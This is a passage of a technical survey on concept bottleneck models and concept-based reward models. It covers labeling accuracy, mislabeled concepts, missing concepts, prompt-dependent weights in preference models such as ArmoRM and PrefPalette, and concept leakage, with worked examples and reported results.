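Later methods changed parts of this recipe. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to medical images with concepts from GPT-4o and a version of CLIP trained on chest x-rays. *DCBM* (2024) takes concepts from the images instead of from a language model, on the grounds that text can add distinctions that an image classifier does not make. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) removes CLIP too and reports higher accuracy than supervised bottlenecks that rely on it, although a model can classify well with concepts that are wrong.

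### Good predictions from bad concepts

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing machine labels with human or otherwise known ones. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated images of coloured shapes, predict a celebrity's gender from a photograph, and identify a bird's species in the bird dataset. Every model received the same concept list, so differences between models could not come from the list.

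Debole and colleagues first checked the labels, measuring precision (the share of "present" labels that were right) and recall (the share of present concepts that the labeller found). On the birds, Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a text description, had 0.97 precision and 0.90 recall. On the faces, the best labeller was LLaVA, a small vision-language model, with 0.69 precision and 0.67 recall. On the shapes, CLIP had the highest precision, but it was only 0.32, and its recall was 0.30. Since the concepts there were simple colours and shapes, they suspect that the artificial images differ too much from the models' training images.

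They then trained bottleneck models on the labels. Each cell below gives the F1 score on the task, followed by the average AUC of the concept scores against the true concept values.

| Model (source of concept labels) | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (dataset labels) | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Label-free bottleneck (CLIP) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
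| LaBo, which feeds CLIP scores straight to the final layer | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| Simple bottleneck (LLaVA) | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

Models could score well on the task without accurate concepts. On the faces, every machine-labelled model matched or beat the standard bottleneck, even though the machine-labelled models' concepts were much less accurate. On the birds, the label-free model predicted species better than VLG-CBM, although VLG-CBM's concepts were far more accurate.

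The absolute AUC values are puzzling. Guessing gives 0.5, so an average of 0.25 would mean that the scores tend to rank negative examples above positive ones, and poor labels alone seem unlikely to cause that. The gap between the models is safer evidence than the absolute values.

Debole and colleagues also measured disentanglement, which is high when each concept score carries information about only one true concept. On the faces, it was 0.74 for the standard bottleneck and between 0.21 and 0.39 for the others. (They measured leakage as well, which a later section covers.)

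A longer list of concepts can hide the problem. The original papers on these methods reported better results on birds using up to ten thousand concepts written by a language model. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list carries more information about the target, even when the concepts are meaningless.

This can make corrections lower accuracy, as they did in the robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues. They trained a label-free bottleneck on 12 concepts labelled by CLIP, and it classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. Replacing all its uncertain concept scores with the true values lowered accuracy to 53.6%, close to chance. The model had been relying on information in its scores beyond whether each concept was present, and the corrections removed that information. Skirzyński and colleagues also saw accuracy drop after corrections on two real datasets.

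Both studies used images, and their labellers are old or small by 2026 standards. A current language model may label "hedges" in a written reply much more accurately. Researchers working with preference data still need to measure labelling accuracy for each concept, because the accuracy of the final predictions doesn't show it.

### What wrong labels do to training

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* flips concept labels at random in the training data to measure how much wrong labels reduce accuracy. Accuracy on the birds fell from 74.3% with the original labels to 50.4% with 20% of them flipped, and to 4.0% with 40% flipped. On a dataset of 50 animal species, accuracy fell more slowly, from 86.5% to 82.3% and then 41.9%. Flipping concept labels alone reduced accuracy almost as much as flipping both concept and species labels.

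The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the bird concepts, which lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, the model was right about these concepts only 40% of the time, compared with 99% for the rest. They also tended to be the important ones, since for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all in this group.

Random label flips distort rare concepts most, because false positives can outnumber the correct positive labels. Suppose 5% of replies refuse the request and a labeller gets 10% of labels wrong at random. Of 1,000 replies, the labeller marks 45 of the 50 refusals as refusals, but also 95 of the 950 other replies. Only about a third of the replies labelled as refusals are refusals.

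Correcting concepts after training could not fully repair a model trained on flipped labels. With every concept set to its true value, the bird model trained on the original labels reached 99.8% accuracy, while the one trained with 40% of labels flipped reached 53.1%. The second model's target predictor had learned the wrong weights, so it made errors even with correct concept values.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling* proposes a loss that relies less on the concept labels being correct. The loss is adapted from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of outputs. Here the preference is between two sets of concept labels rather than two replies.

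The usual loss treats every label as correct. The new loss assumes only that the dataset's labels $c$ are better than a set $c'$ that the model draws at random from its own current predictions $\pi$. In its basic form, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(c \mid x) - \log \pi(c' \mid x)\big)$$

If the model draws the same labels as the dataset, the loss is constant and the model isn't updated. On average, this multiplies each ordinary update by the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the dataset's label. When the model gives the dataset's label a probability of 0.9, the update shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. At 0.5, it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, so a wrong label has half as much influence. But if the model gives a wrong label a probability of only 0.1, the update is still 0.81 instead of 0.9. The loss also weakens the effect of correct labels, because it doesn't distinguish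 them from wrong ones.

It still helped in the paper's experiments. On the birds, it raised a joint model's accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0% with no errors added to the labels. A more realistic test flipped 10% of the labels that crowd workers were most confident about, rising to 40% of those they were least confident about. Accuracy was 73.3% with the usual loss and 79.3% with the new one. On the celebrity photographs, the new loss improved the task result but made the concept scores slightly less accurate.

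The model trained with the usual loss dropped only two points in that test, far less than in the study with purely random flips. One likely reason is that *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* mainly used independent training, where wrong concept labels affect both halves of the model. In joint training, correct species labels can compensate for wrong concept labels, but they may do so by making the concept scores a poorer match for the concepts they are named after.

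### Concepts missing from the list

Even perfect labels can't make up for a concept missing from the list. Skirzyński and colleagues could measure the effect of a missing concept because they had written the rule that determined each robot's type. Five features, such as a closed mouth, each add 6 points towards one type. Pointy feet add 8, knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. A model given every feature would predict the type correctly 99% of the time.

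A concept list based on a limited sample might omit some of the foot shapes in the test images. When the list named only six of the ten shapes, the bottleneck model classified 77.6% of the images correctly. Perfect corrections raised this to 85.7%, still below the end-to-end network's 88%. The unlisted foot shapes caused most of the remaining errors. After corrections, the model classified 77% of the robots with those shapes correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

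A missing concept can also distort the concepts that are on the list. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, describe a case in which a hidden concept makes the relationships between known concepts inconsistent. Suppose that replies with more concrete steps tend to hedge less, while length, which nobody listed, rises with both. Knowing about length alone, we would expect steps and hedging to rise together, but they don't. In general, known concepts $r$ and $l$ are "frustrated" by a hidden concept $j$ if

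$$\text{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{rj} S_{lj})$$

where $Z$ measures how the known concepts relate to each other and $S$ how each relates to the hidden one.

Parisini and colleagues work out the effect for a simplified case with normally distributed concepts and linear relationships. The best accuracy that any model can reach from the known concepts alone is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}$$

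$T_1$ is the information about the target in the known concepts, and $T_3$ is the hidden concepts' influence that can be recovered from the known ones. $T_2$ is positive if the hidden influence reinforces the known concepts and negative if it opposes them. In the denominator, $T_4$ is the hidden influence that cannot be recovered, and $\sigma^2$ is noise in the target. If $T_1$ and the denominator are both 1 and the hidden concepts are unrelated to the known ones, the limit is 75%. With $T_3 = 0.1$, the limit rises to 79% if $T_2 = 0.3$ and falls to 70% if $T_2 = -0.3$.

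In 600 simulated datasets, frustration, where hidden concepts oppose the known ones, lowered the accuracy of bottleneck models and worsened their concept scores. Ordinary networks did equally well with opposing or reinforcing hidden concepts, so frustration had not made the task harder in general.

Parisini and colleagues compare the bottleneck's concept directions with sparse autoencoder features to detect frustration without knowing the missing concept. They give more weight to directions that strongly affect an ordinary classifier's uncertain predictions. They tested this on 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic, with "positive sentiment" and "negative sentiment" as the known concepts. Adding "sentiment intensity" reduced the measured frustration, and a similar test with gulls and terns gave the same result. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.0488 in both tests. The researchers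 also chose the missing concept themselves, so neither test shows that the method can find a concept nobody had thought of.

### Preparing a list for a preference task

An analyst can check much of this before training a bottleneck. For questions like the one about the deposit, the analyst can draft a list of concepts by reading a sample of pairs and asking a language model how the replies in many more pairs differ. The analyst should immediately remove concepts that restate the verdict, such as "better advice".

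A person should check each merger that an embedding filter proposes, because opposites such as "formal tone" and "informal tone" may have similar embeddings. A pilot round of labelling can reveal other duplicates. If "hedges" and "recommends a lawyer" almost always occur together, the data cannot separate their effects. The pilot also identifies concepts that can explain few of the choices because they rarely differ between the two replies in a pair.

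Two people should then label the same few hundred examples separately. Raw agreement is misleading for rare concepts. If each labeller marks a random 5% of replies as refusals, they will agree on 90.5% of replies by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. In this example, 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. If the labellers disagree about a concept, its definition needs rewriting. If they agree with each other but not with the language model, the analyst should improve the model's instructions or have people label that concept.

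The last check is whether the human labels predict the choices. The analyst fits a logistic regression from the concept labels to the verdicts and computes its AUC on held-out pairs, then does the same for an opaque model trained on the full text of the same pairs. With only 200 held-out pairs, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a small gap between the two models could be due to chance.

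If the opaque model predicts preferences clearly better than the regression, the pairs that the regression gets confidently wrong are the best place to look for a missing concept. Any concept added this way needs to be tested on fresh pairs. Alternatively, the list of concepts may be complete but the regression too simple. For example, hedging might improve a reply to a legal question but worsen one about cooking, and a single weight cannot represent both effects. In that case, a more flexible model fitted to the same concept labels and the topic of the prompt would close much of the gap.

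## Concept bottlenecks that predict preferences

The x-ray and bird models take one input and predict one target, but a preference decision involves two replies to the same prompt. A bottleneck can handle this, as in the deposit example, by adding up the weighted differences between the replies' concept scores.

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) describes an early model of this kind. A language model such as GPT-3.5 scores a reply on one feature at a time, and a logistic regression combines the scores. Each feature has the same weight for every prompt, so the model is easy to interpret. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear model with 50 features to a collection of choices between assistant replies. The largest weights are on "includes educational content" (0.283) and "implies a misunderstanding" (−0.215).

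Several later models make each concept's weight depend on the prompt, because a concept can matter more for some prompts than for others.

### Scoring a pair

The Concept Bottleneck Reward Model of Laguna and colleagues gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ the reward

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is the reply's score on concept $k$ and $w_k$ is that concept's weight for this prompt. One small network computes the weights from the prompt alone, and another computes the concept scores from the prompt and reply together. Two replies to the same prompt share the same weights, so the gap between their rewards is

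$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\big[c_k(x,y) - c_k(x,y')\big]$$

The prompt can change how much hedging matters, but it cannot favour either reply unless their concept scores differ.

Suppose the tenant from the deposit example receives two new replies, C and D, and a different judge compares them. C gives more concrete steps than D, hedges more, and is shorter. For this prompt, the model's weights are 0.9 for concrete steps, −0.5 for hedging and 0.3 for length.

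| Concept | C's score minus D's | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives concrete steps | 1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| hedges | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| length | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to 0.1, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.52 that C wins. Setting the hedging difference to 0, as if both replies hedged equally, raises the sum to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65.

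For each reply and concept, the network outputs a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance instead of a single score. The difference between two replies' scores on a concept is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. If every score in the example has a standard deviation of 0.5, the reward gap of 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.76, so the probability that the gap is positive is only slightly above 50%. This calculation assumes that errors on different concepts are independent, which is doubtful for concepts such as hedging and length because text that the model misclassifies as a caveat may affect several scores at once.

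### Relative labels and the joint loss

Laguna and colleagues train the model on relative labels, so the labeller only has to decide which of two replies is more helpful, not whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4 for helpfulness. These labels record the direction of a difference but not its size. A pair gets the same hedging label whether one reply has a single extra caveat or consists entirely of caveats.

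With relative labels, as with Bradley-Terry scores, only the differences between replies' scores are meaningful. A hedging score of 2 for a single reply means nothing by itself, but a difference of 0 means that two replies hedge equally. This is why the intervention in the example equalised the replies' hedging scores instead of setting C's score to some chosen value.

The model trains on choices and concept labels together, weighting the two losses equally, as in Koh's joint scheme with $\lambda = 1$. Both losses are cross-entropy, the same negative-logarithm penalty that reward models use for choices. As in Koh's joint scheme, concept scores can drift from their labels.

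### Choosing which labels to buy

To reduce labelling, Laguna and colleagues train the model on a few labels, use it to choose which labels to collect next, and repeat. Each label covers one concept for one pair, so a developer might collect a hedging label for one pair and a readability label for another. They compare four rules for choosing the next labels.

The baseline is to choose at random. The variance rule picks the candidates where the model's predicted concept difference has the largest variance. The influence rule favours concepts that could change the decision, scoring each candidate by how far the reward gap moves after an intervention on the concept, plus a tenth of the variance. In the example, equalising the replies on concrete steps moves the gap by 0.9, hedging by 0.5 and length by 0.3, so if the variances were equal, the rule would pick the label for concrete steps first.

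The last rule, expected information gain, estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model itself. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, which the data have not fully determined, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin. The expected gain from a label $s$ is

$$\text{gain} = H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(s \mid \theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(s \mid \theta)\big]$$

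The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative. If two equally plausible versions of the model both give a 50% probability that C hedges more than D, the gain is 0, because the label is equally likely under both and cannot favour either. If one version instead gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.71 bits because the label will be strong evidence against one of them.

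The experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Llama 2 7B, released before UltraFeedback, converted the texts into embeddings.

Expected information gain improved concept accuracy fastest over five runs, followed by the influence rule. The variance rule made little difference, probably because high variance often marks pairs on which the concept is ambiguous, and another label doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Preference accuracy was about the same under all four rules. The results appear only as curves, without an estimate of how many labels the best rule saves.

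The stable preference accuracy cannot show that ten concepts account for anyone's real choices, because Laguna and colleagues computed each preference label as a linear combination of the ten concept labels rather than using independent judgments. This guaranteed that the concepts were sufficient to predict the labels. The experiment therefore tests how efficiently the model learns concepts. If the combination was the same for every prompt, as the description suggests, the model also had no prompt-dependent weighting to learn.

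When Laguna and colleagues repeated the experiment with embeddings from Llama 3 8B, acquiring concept labels brought little or no improvement. The ten concepts already correlated strongly with directions in the embeddings. They suspect that Llama 3 was trained on UltraFeedback, since the dataset came out before the model's training cutoff. Llama 3 may also represent text better than Llama 2. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but testing both encoders on newly written prompts and responses would help, because neither could have been trained on them.

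### ArmoRM and its overlapping objectives

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had already presented ArmoRM, a reward model that weights named scores differently depending on the prompt. It learns from absolute ratings instead of comparisons. Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons discard information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 becomes the same training example as a pair rated 2 and 3.

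ArmoRM starts with a Llama 3 8B reward model that other researchers had trained on preferences. Wang and colleagues froze this network and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings from eight datasets, such as helpfulness, code readability and safety. A second, smaller network reads the prompt and outputs a weight for each rating, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. This smaller network learns from pairwise choices while everything else stays frozen. The method resembles Koh's sequential scheme, except that the frozen network had learned from preferences before the concept layer was added.

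Most of the 19 ratings rise with the length of the reply, and weights that cannot be negative cannot cancel this out. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the adjusted rating has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If a reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for verbosity, and $\lambda_i$ is 0.4, its adjusted helpfulness is $0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The correction removes the average relationship between the rating and verbosity in one dataset, but length may still matter on particular kinds of prompt or in other data.

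On RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. The improvement over the starting model came from difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1), reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and safety (92.2 against 87.8). On ordinary chat, ArmoRM did slightly worse than the starting model. ArmoRM also used new ratings and more preference data, and Wang and colleagues did not test how much the named ratings alone contributed.

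Laguna and colleagues raise several objections to ArmoRM as an explanation. Its list of scores contains near-duplicates, since both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback supply a helpfulness rating, and HelpSteer's "correctness" is close to UltraFeedback's "truthfulness". Wang and colleagues kept these scores separate because human annotators rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, using different instructions. But when scores nearly coincide, their effects are hard to separate from the data, so a small weight on one helpfulness score doesn't mean that helpfulness matters little.

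Another objection is that each rating covers only the examples in its own dataset. No training response is rated for both code readability and honesty, for instance, so differences between datasets can look like differences between concepts. The starting network had also already been trained on the same kind of preference data, which makes it even harder to tell what a score measures. Wang and colleagues report no test of whether the concept scores are accurate.

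Laguna and colleagues also object that ArmoRM assumes access to all concept labels. This seems less serious, because the training ignores missing ratings. A more basic problem is that ArmoRM's concepts include "overall score" and "overall quality". These are already overall judgments, so a large weight on either doesn't explain why a response was preferred.

### Letting a language model find the concepts

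ArmoRM's list of concepts depended on which ratings already existed. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) instead have a language model draft the list from the preference data. They study eight domains: five sets of Reddit questions (general, travel, food, legal, and book and film recommendations), software questions from Stack Overflow, a safety dataset called PKU, and UltraFeedback. Each domain has 800 pairs, half for finding concepts and half for fitting and testing the model that predicts preferences.

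For each domain, Calderon and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 300 batches of five pairs and had it propose ten concepts per batch that might explain why one response won. It tended to repeat general ideas such as helpfulness, so for half the batches they instructed it to look for other ideas. Removing duplicates left 624 concepts. They call the 75 that came up in at least four of the eight domains *shared*, and treat the rest as specific to particular domains.

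The same language model then labels each pair on the concepts it identifies as relevant to the prompt. In one version, it determines which response fits the concept's definition better, giving a value of 1, −1 or 0. It compares the responses twice, once in each order, and contradictory results count as 0. In the other version, it rates each response separately on a scale from 1 to 7, and the concept value is the difference between the two ratings.

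The final step is a logistic regression in which the weights for domain $d$ have two parts:

$$\beta^{(d)} = b + s^{(d)}$$

The vector $b$ is the same in every domain, and $s^{(d)}$ is the adjustment for domain $d$. Let $z_i$ be the concept values for pair $i$, $t_i$ the predictor's choice (1 or −1), and $\ell$ the logistic loss. Training minimises

$$\sum_{d}\sum_{i \in d}\Big[\ell\big(t_i,\,(b+s^{(d)})\cdot z_i\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(t_i,\,b\cdot z_i\big)\Big] + \lambda_b\lVert b\rVert_1 + \lambda_s\sum_d \lVert s^{(d)}\rVert_1$$

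The first loss trains the model to predict choices accurately within each domain. The second trains $b$ to predict choices without any adjustment, so the model can also handle domains that were not in the training data. The last two terms penalise the total size of the weights, which sets many to exactly zero. A domain therefore gets its own adjustment only if this improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

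Calderon and colleagues report each concept's importance as a lift, the average percentage change in the probability of winning when the concept's value rises by one. For small weights, the lift is roughly 50 times the weight. If clarity had a shared weight of 0.08 and an adjustment of 0.04 for legal questions, its lift would be about 4% in general and 6% for legal questions. A 6% lift would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 53%.

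They fitted this model to twelve predictors: human choices, two reward models, and nine judges made from five language models with different prompting methods. For some of these predictors, the table shows the percentage of choices that the version with direct comparisons reproduced. The last column shows the results for a simpler regression on the shared concepts, with the same weights in every domain.

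| Predictor | Full model | Full model, unseen domain | Shared concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 65.5 | 62.9 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| QRM (reward model) | 69.6 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Skywork (reward model) | 69.7 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.7 |

On human choices, the version with separate ratings reached 66.0% accuracy. This matched the best opaque system tested, an ensemble of eight Gemini 1.5 Flash judges with ten worked examples each, and was about level with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B at 65.8%. The regression was therefore readable with little loss of accuracy. "Human" is a loose description, because UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 and the Reddit and Stack Overflow choices come from upvotes.

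The higher figures for language-model judges should also be read with some caution. Calderon and colleagues removed pairs on which a judge's preference changed when the order of the responses changed, and those pairs are probably the hardest to predict. The method best reproduced the preferences of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also labelled the concepts. If Gemini tends to rate the response it prefers as clearer, deeper and more relevant, its concept labels will partly reflect that preference.

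Six people each judged 400 concept comparisons to check the labelling. Gemini agreed with their majority vote at a kappa of 0.33, while the people agreed with one another at 0.27. Gemini passed Calderon and colleagues' statistical test for whether a model can replace a human annotator. But the low agreement among people suggests that many of the concepts, or their definitions, were too vague to label reliably.

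### Testing those explanations

Calderon and colleagues tested whether judges respond to the concepts with the largest weights. They had two language models answer 400 new prompts, first normally and then with instructions to consider a judge's top four concepts. As a control, the models also wrote answers using four random concepts from the same domain. The judge compared each guided answer with the normal one, and ties counted as half a win.

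When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them, answers guided by the top concepts had a win rate of 85.9%, compared with 65.1% for answers guided by random concepts. The corresponding win rates were 68.7% and 58.6% with GPT-4o as the judge, and 55.1% and 44.1% with the reward model QRM. When Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the answers, the top concepts also had a higher win rate than random ones with every judge, although their win rate with QRM was only 50.1%.

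This is better evidence than predictive accuracy because the text itself changed. Because four concepts were tested together, it does not confirm any single weight. The random control shows that the chosen concepts work better than arbitrary ones, but they might improve an answer for any judge. Using another judge's top concepts as a control would test whether the explanation is specific to this judge.

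A second test used ties, the pairs on which a judge's verdict depended on the order of the responses. Calderon and colleagues asked the judge which response did better on four concepts, then measured how much agreement with human choices improved. For Gemini 1.5 Flash's own ties, random concepts raised agreement by 1.8 percentage points, the judge's top concepts by 2.2, and the human top concepts by 2.9. The four concepts that mattered much more to people than to the judge raised it most, by 5.2 points. The ranking varied in other settings, but these last concepts usually did best.

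The fitted weights also suggest how people and judges differ. Clarity, authority and confidence had large weights for human choices. Accuracy and factuality were among GPT-4o's top concepts but had no weight for people. Calderon and colleagues suggest that Reddit readers reward answers that sound expert because they can't easily check the facts. They caution that the method is not causal and that a linear model may miss more complicated rules. The project cost about $2,000, mostly for the many language-model calls that labelling requires.

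### PrefPalette

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) gets relative labels without asking anyone to compare two replies. Llama 3 405B rewrites a Reddit comment at several levels of one attribute, such as formality, while trying to keep everything else the same. The more formal version of any pair is therefore known in advance, and a small model learns to score formality from these pairs. *PrefPalette* does this for 19 attributes: nine social norms, such as politeness and sarcasm, and ten values, such as tradition and security.

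These scores may partly reflect how Llama writes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used two language models with the same instructions to generate contrasting texts for six concepts, and found that the resulting concept directions depended on which model wrote the texts.

PrefPalette combines the hidden vectors of the 19 attribute models, using weights that depend on the post and the comment, and adds the result to an encoding of the full text. It correctly predicted which comment had more net votes 84.9% of the time, on average over 45 Reddit communities. The same system without attributes reached 83.7%, and GPT-4o, which had no training on these communities, reached 57.9%. The attributes added only 1.2 points, so most of the advantage over GPT-4o came from training on Reddit votes.

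The text encoding gives PrefPalette a side channel. Li and colleagues also switch off the attribute input more and more often during training so that the final model can run without it, which leaves no sarcasm score to correct when the model makes a prediction. The attention weights still describe communities plausibly, with verbosity ranking highest on the forum AskHistorians. However, the weights are always positive, so they cannot show whether a community likes or dislikes an attribute. Longer comments did better on AskHistorians, but the correlation between verbosity and preference was only 0.12.

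### What prompt-dependent weights cost

A statement such as "the judge likes detail" corresponds to a single weight when a model's weights are fixed, but when they depend on the prompt, the weight on detail can differ for every prompt. Suppose a model gives detail a weight of +0.8 on legal questions and −0.4 on requests for a quick fact, and the data contain equally many of each. The average weight is +0.2, which is not the weight for either type of prompt. An analyst therefore has to report the distribution of weights, or at least the average for each type of prompt and the share of prompts with a positive weight.

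Some models multiply concept scores by weights computed from the input. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that if a deep network can set these weights freely, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. To address this, they add a training penalty that makes the weights change slowly between similar inputs.

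The reward model of Laguna and colleagues has a partial safeguard, because its weights depend only on the prompt. The model scores every reply to the tenant's question with the same weights, so the table for replies C and D shows its calculation exactly. However, the reward formula allows the weights to change when the tenant words the question differently. An analyst can test this by paraphrasing prompts and measuring how much the weights change.

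Large weights can also mislead, because a concept affects the choice only if the two replies differ on it. For a legal question, concrete steps may have a weight of 0.9, but if both replies give the same steps, the concept contributes nothing. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in reward models that combine 20 learned scoring heads, called experts, with weights set by the prompt. Researchers usually describe an expert by looking at the prompts on which it has the largest weight. These prompts show where the model uses the expert, but not which replies the expert scores higher. The paper instead ranks pairs of replies by the expert's weight multiplied by the difference between its two scores, the same quantity as a contribution in the table above.

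In a single model trained on Reddit preferences, the expert preferred the same response as the full model on 77.9% of the top pairs by weight and 93.4% of the top pairs by contribution. But removing the expert reversed the model's choice on only about 8% of the top pairs under either ranking. Contribution is a better guide than weight to what an expert prefers, but even a large contribution seldom decides the outcome alone.

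Prompt-dependent weights may also complicate the study of a network's layers. *reward-lens* measured the depth at which half of the final score gap between two responses had appeared. In Skywork, which has a single fixed head, this point was about 90% of the way through the network for every type of pair. In ArmoRM, it was earlier and varied widely from pair to pair, which the paper attributes to the prompt-dependent head.

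The regression by Calderon and colleagues is a compromise that gives each concept one general weight and an adjustment for each domain. Compared with fixed weights on the shared concepts, the full model was 3.2 points more accurate on human choices, but only about half a point more accurate on average for the nine language-model judges. Part of that half-point gain came from adding domain-specific concepts rather than from varying the weights. An analyst explaining a language-model judge should therefore fit fixed weights first, and let them vary with the prompt only if this clearly improves predictions on held-out pairs.

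## When concept scores carry more than their names say

The contribution table for replies C and D explains the choice only if the score called "hedges" measures hedging and nothing else. The score can predict hedging labels almost perfectly and still carry other information, such as clues about which reply will win. Researchers call this extra information "leakage."

### Two kinds of leakage

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, is the average number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. It is 0 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if $A$ settles a question that was otherwise a coin toss. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use it to define two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, the score $\hat C_i$ carries more information about the target $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

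$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Suppose that knowing whether a reply hedges removes 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, but knowing its hedging score removes 0.3 bits. Then at least 0.2 bits must come from information in the score other than whether the reply hedges.

In interconcept leakage, the score for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true values do:

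$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

Hedged replies tend to be longer, so even a perfect hedging score carries some information about length. Leakage is any information about length beyond that amount. It can make a model more accurate, because the hedging score can partly correct errors in the model's estimate of length.

### A hidden bit in one score

Suppose that a concept is unrelated to the target. The concept is whether reply A hedges more than reply B, and the target is whether A wins. The four combinations are equally likely, and a model gives them these scores:

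| A hedges more | A wins | Hedging score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | 0.6 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

Rounding the score at 0.5 always recovers the concept, so concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept carries no information about the verdict, but the score carries one bit, because each of its four values occurs with only one verdict.

A nonlinear head can read this bit by predicting a win when the score is between 0.25 and 0.5 or above 0.75. A linear head using only this score has one cut-off, so it gets at most three of the four cases right. But if the concept list also contains a near-duplicate whose score is always 0 or 1, a linear head can subtract half of that score from this one. The results are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, and a cut-off at 0.25 then gives the correct verdict every time. Using a linear head therefore doesn't prevent the model from reading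 the extra bit when several scores overlap.

Suppose an analyst replaces the scores with the true concept values, 0 and 1. The nonlinear head predicts a loss for 0 and a win for 1, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The analyst would also see that changing the hedging score from 0 to 1 always reverses the prediction, and might conclude that hedging decides the verdict, although the two are unrelated in these data.

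Joint training favors such scores. Perfect concept scores of 0 and 1 give a concept loss of 0, but the head then predicts the verdict no better than chance, for a loss of 0.69. The scores in the table give an average concept loss of 0.31 and a verdict loss close to 0, so the leaky version has the lower total when $\lambda = 1$. A larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty for leakage, but training can reduce that penalty by moving the paired scores closer together. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 carry the same bit at an average concept loss of only 0.015, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 45 before leaving out the bit gave a lower total.

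### Evidence from the knee x-rays

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found leakage by training models on the knee x-rays with one concept each. They compared each model with a predictor given the radiologists' true value for the same concept. One concept gives fairly little information about the overall grade, so a model that relies only on that concept should do about as badly as this predictor. The table gives the root mean square error on the 0–3 severity scale.

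| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as well from one of its ten concept scores as from all ten. Its error using that score alone was 0.44, compared with 0.80 using the concept's true value. The score must have carried a great deal of information about the grade beyond the concept it was named for.

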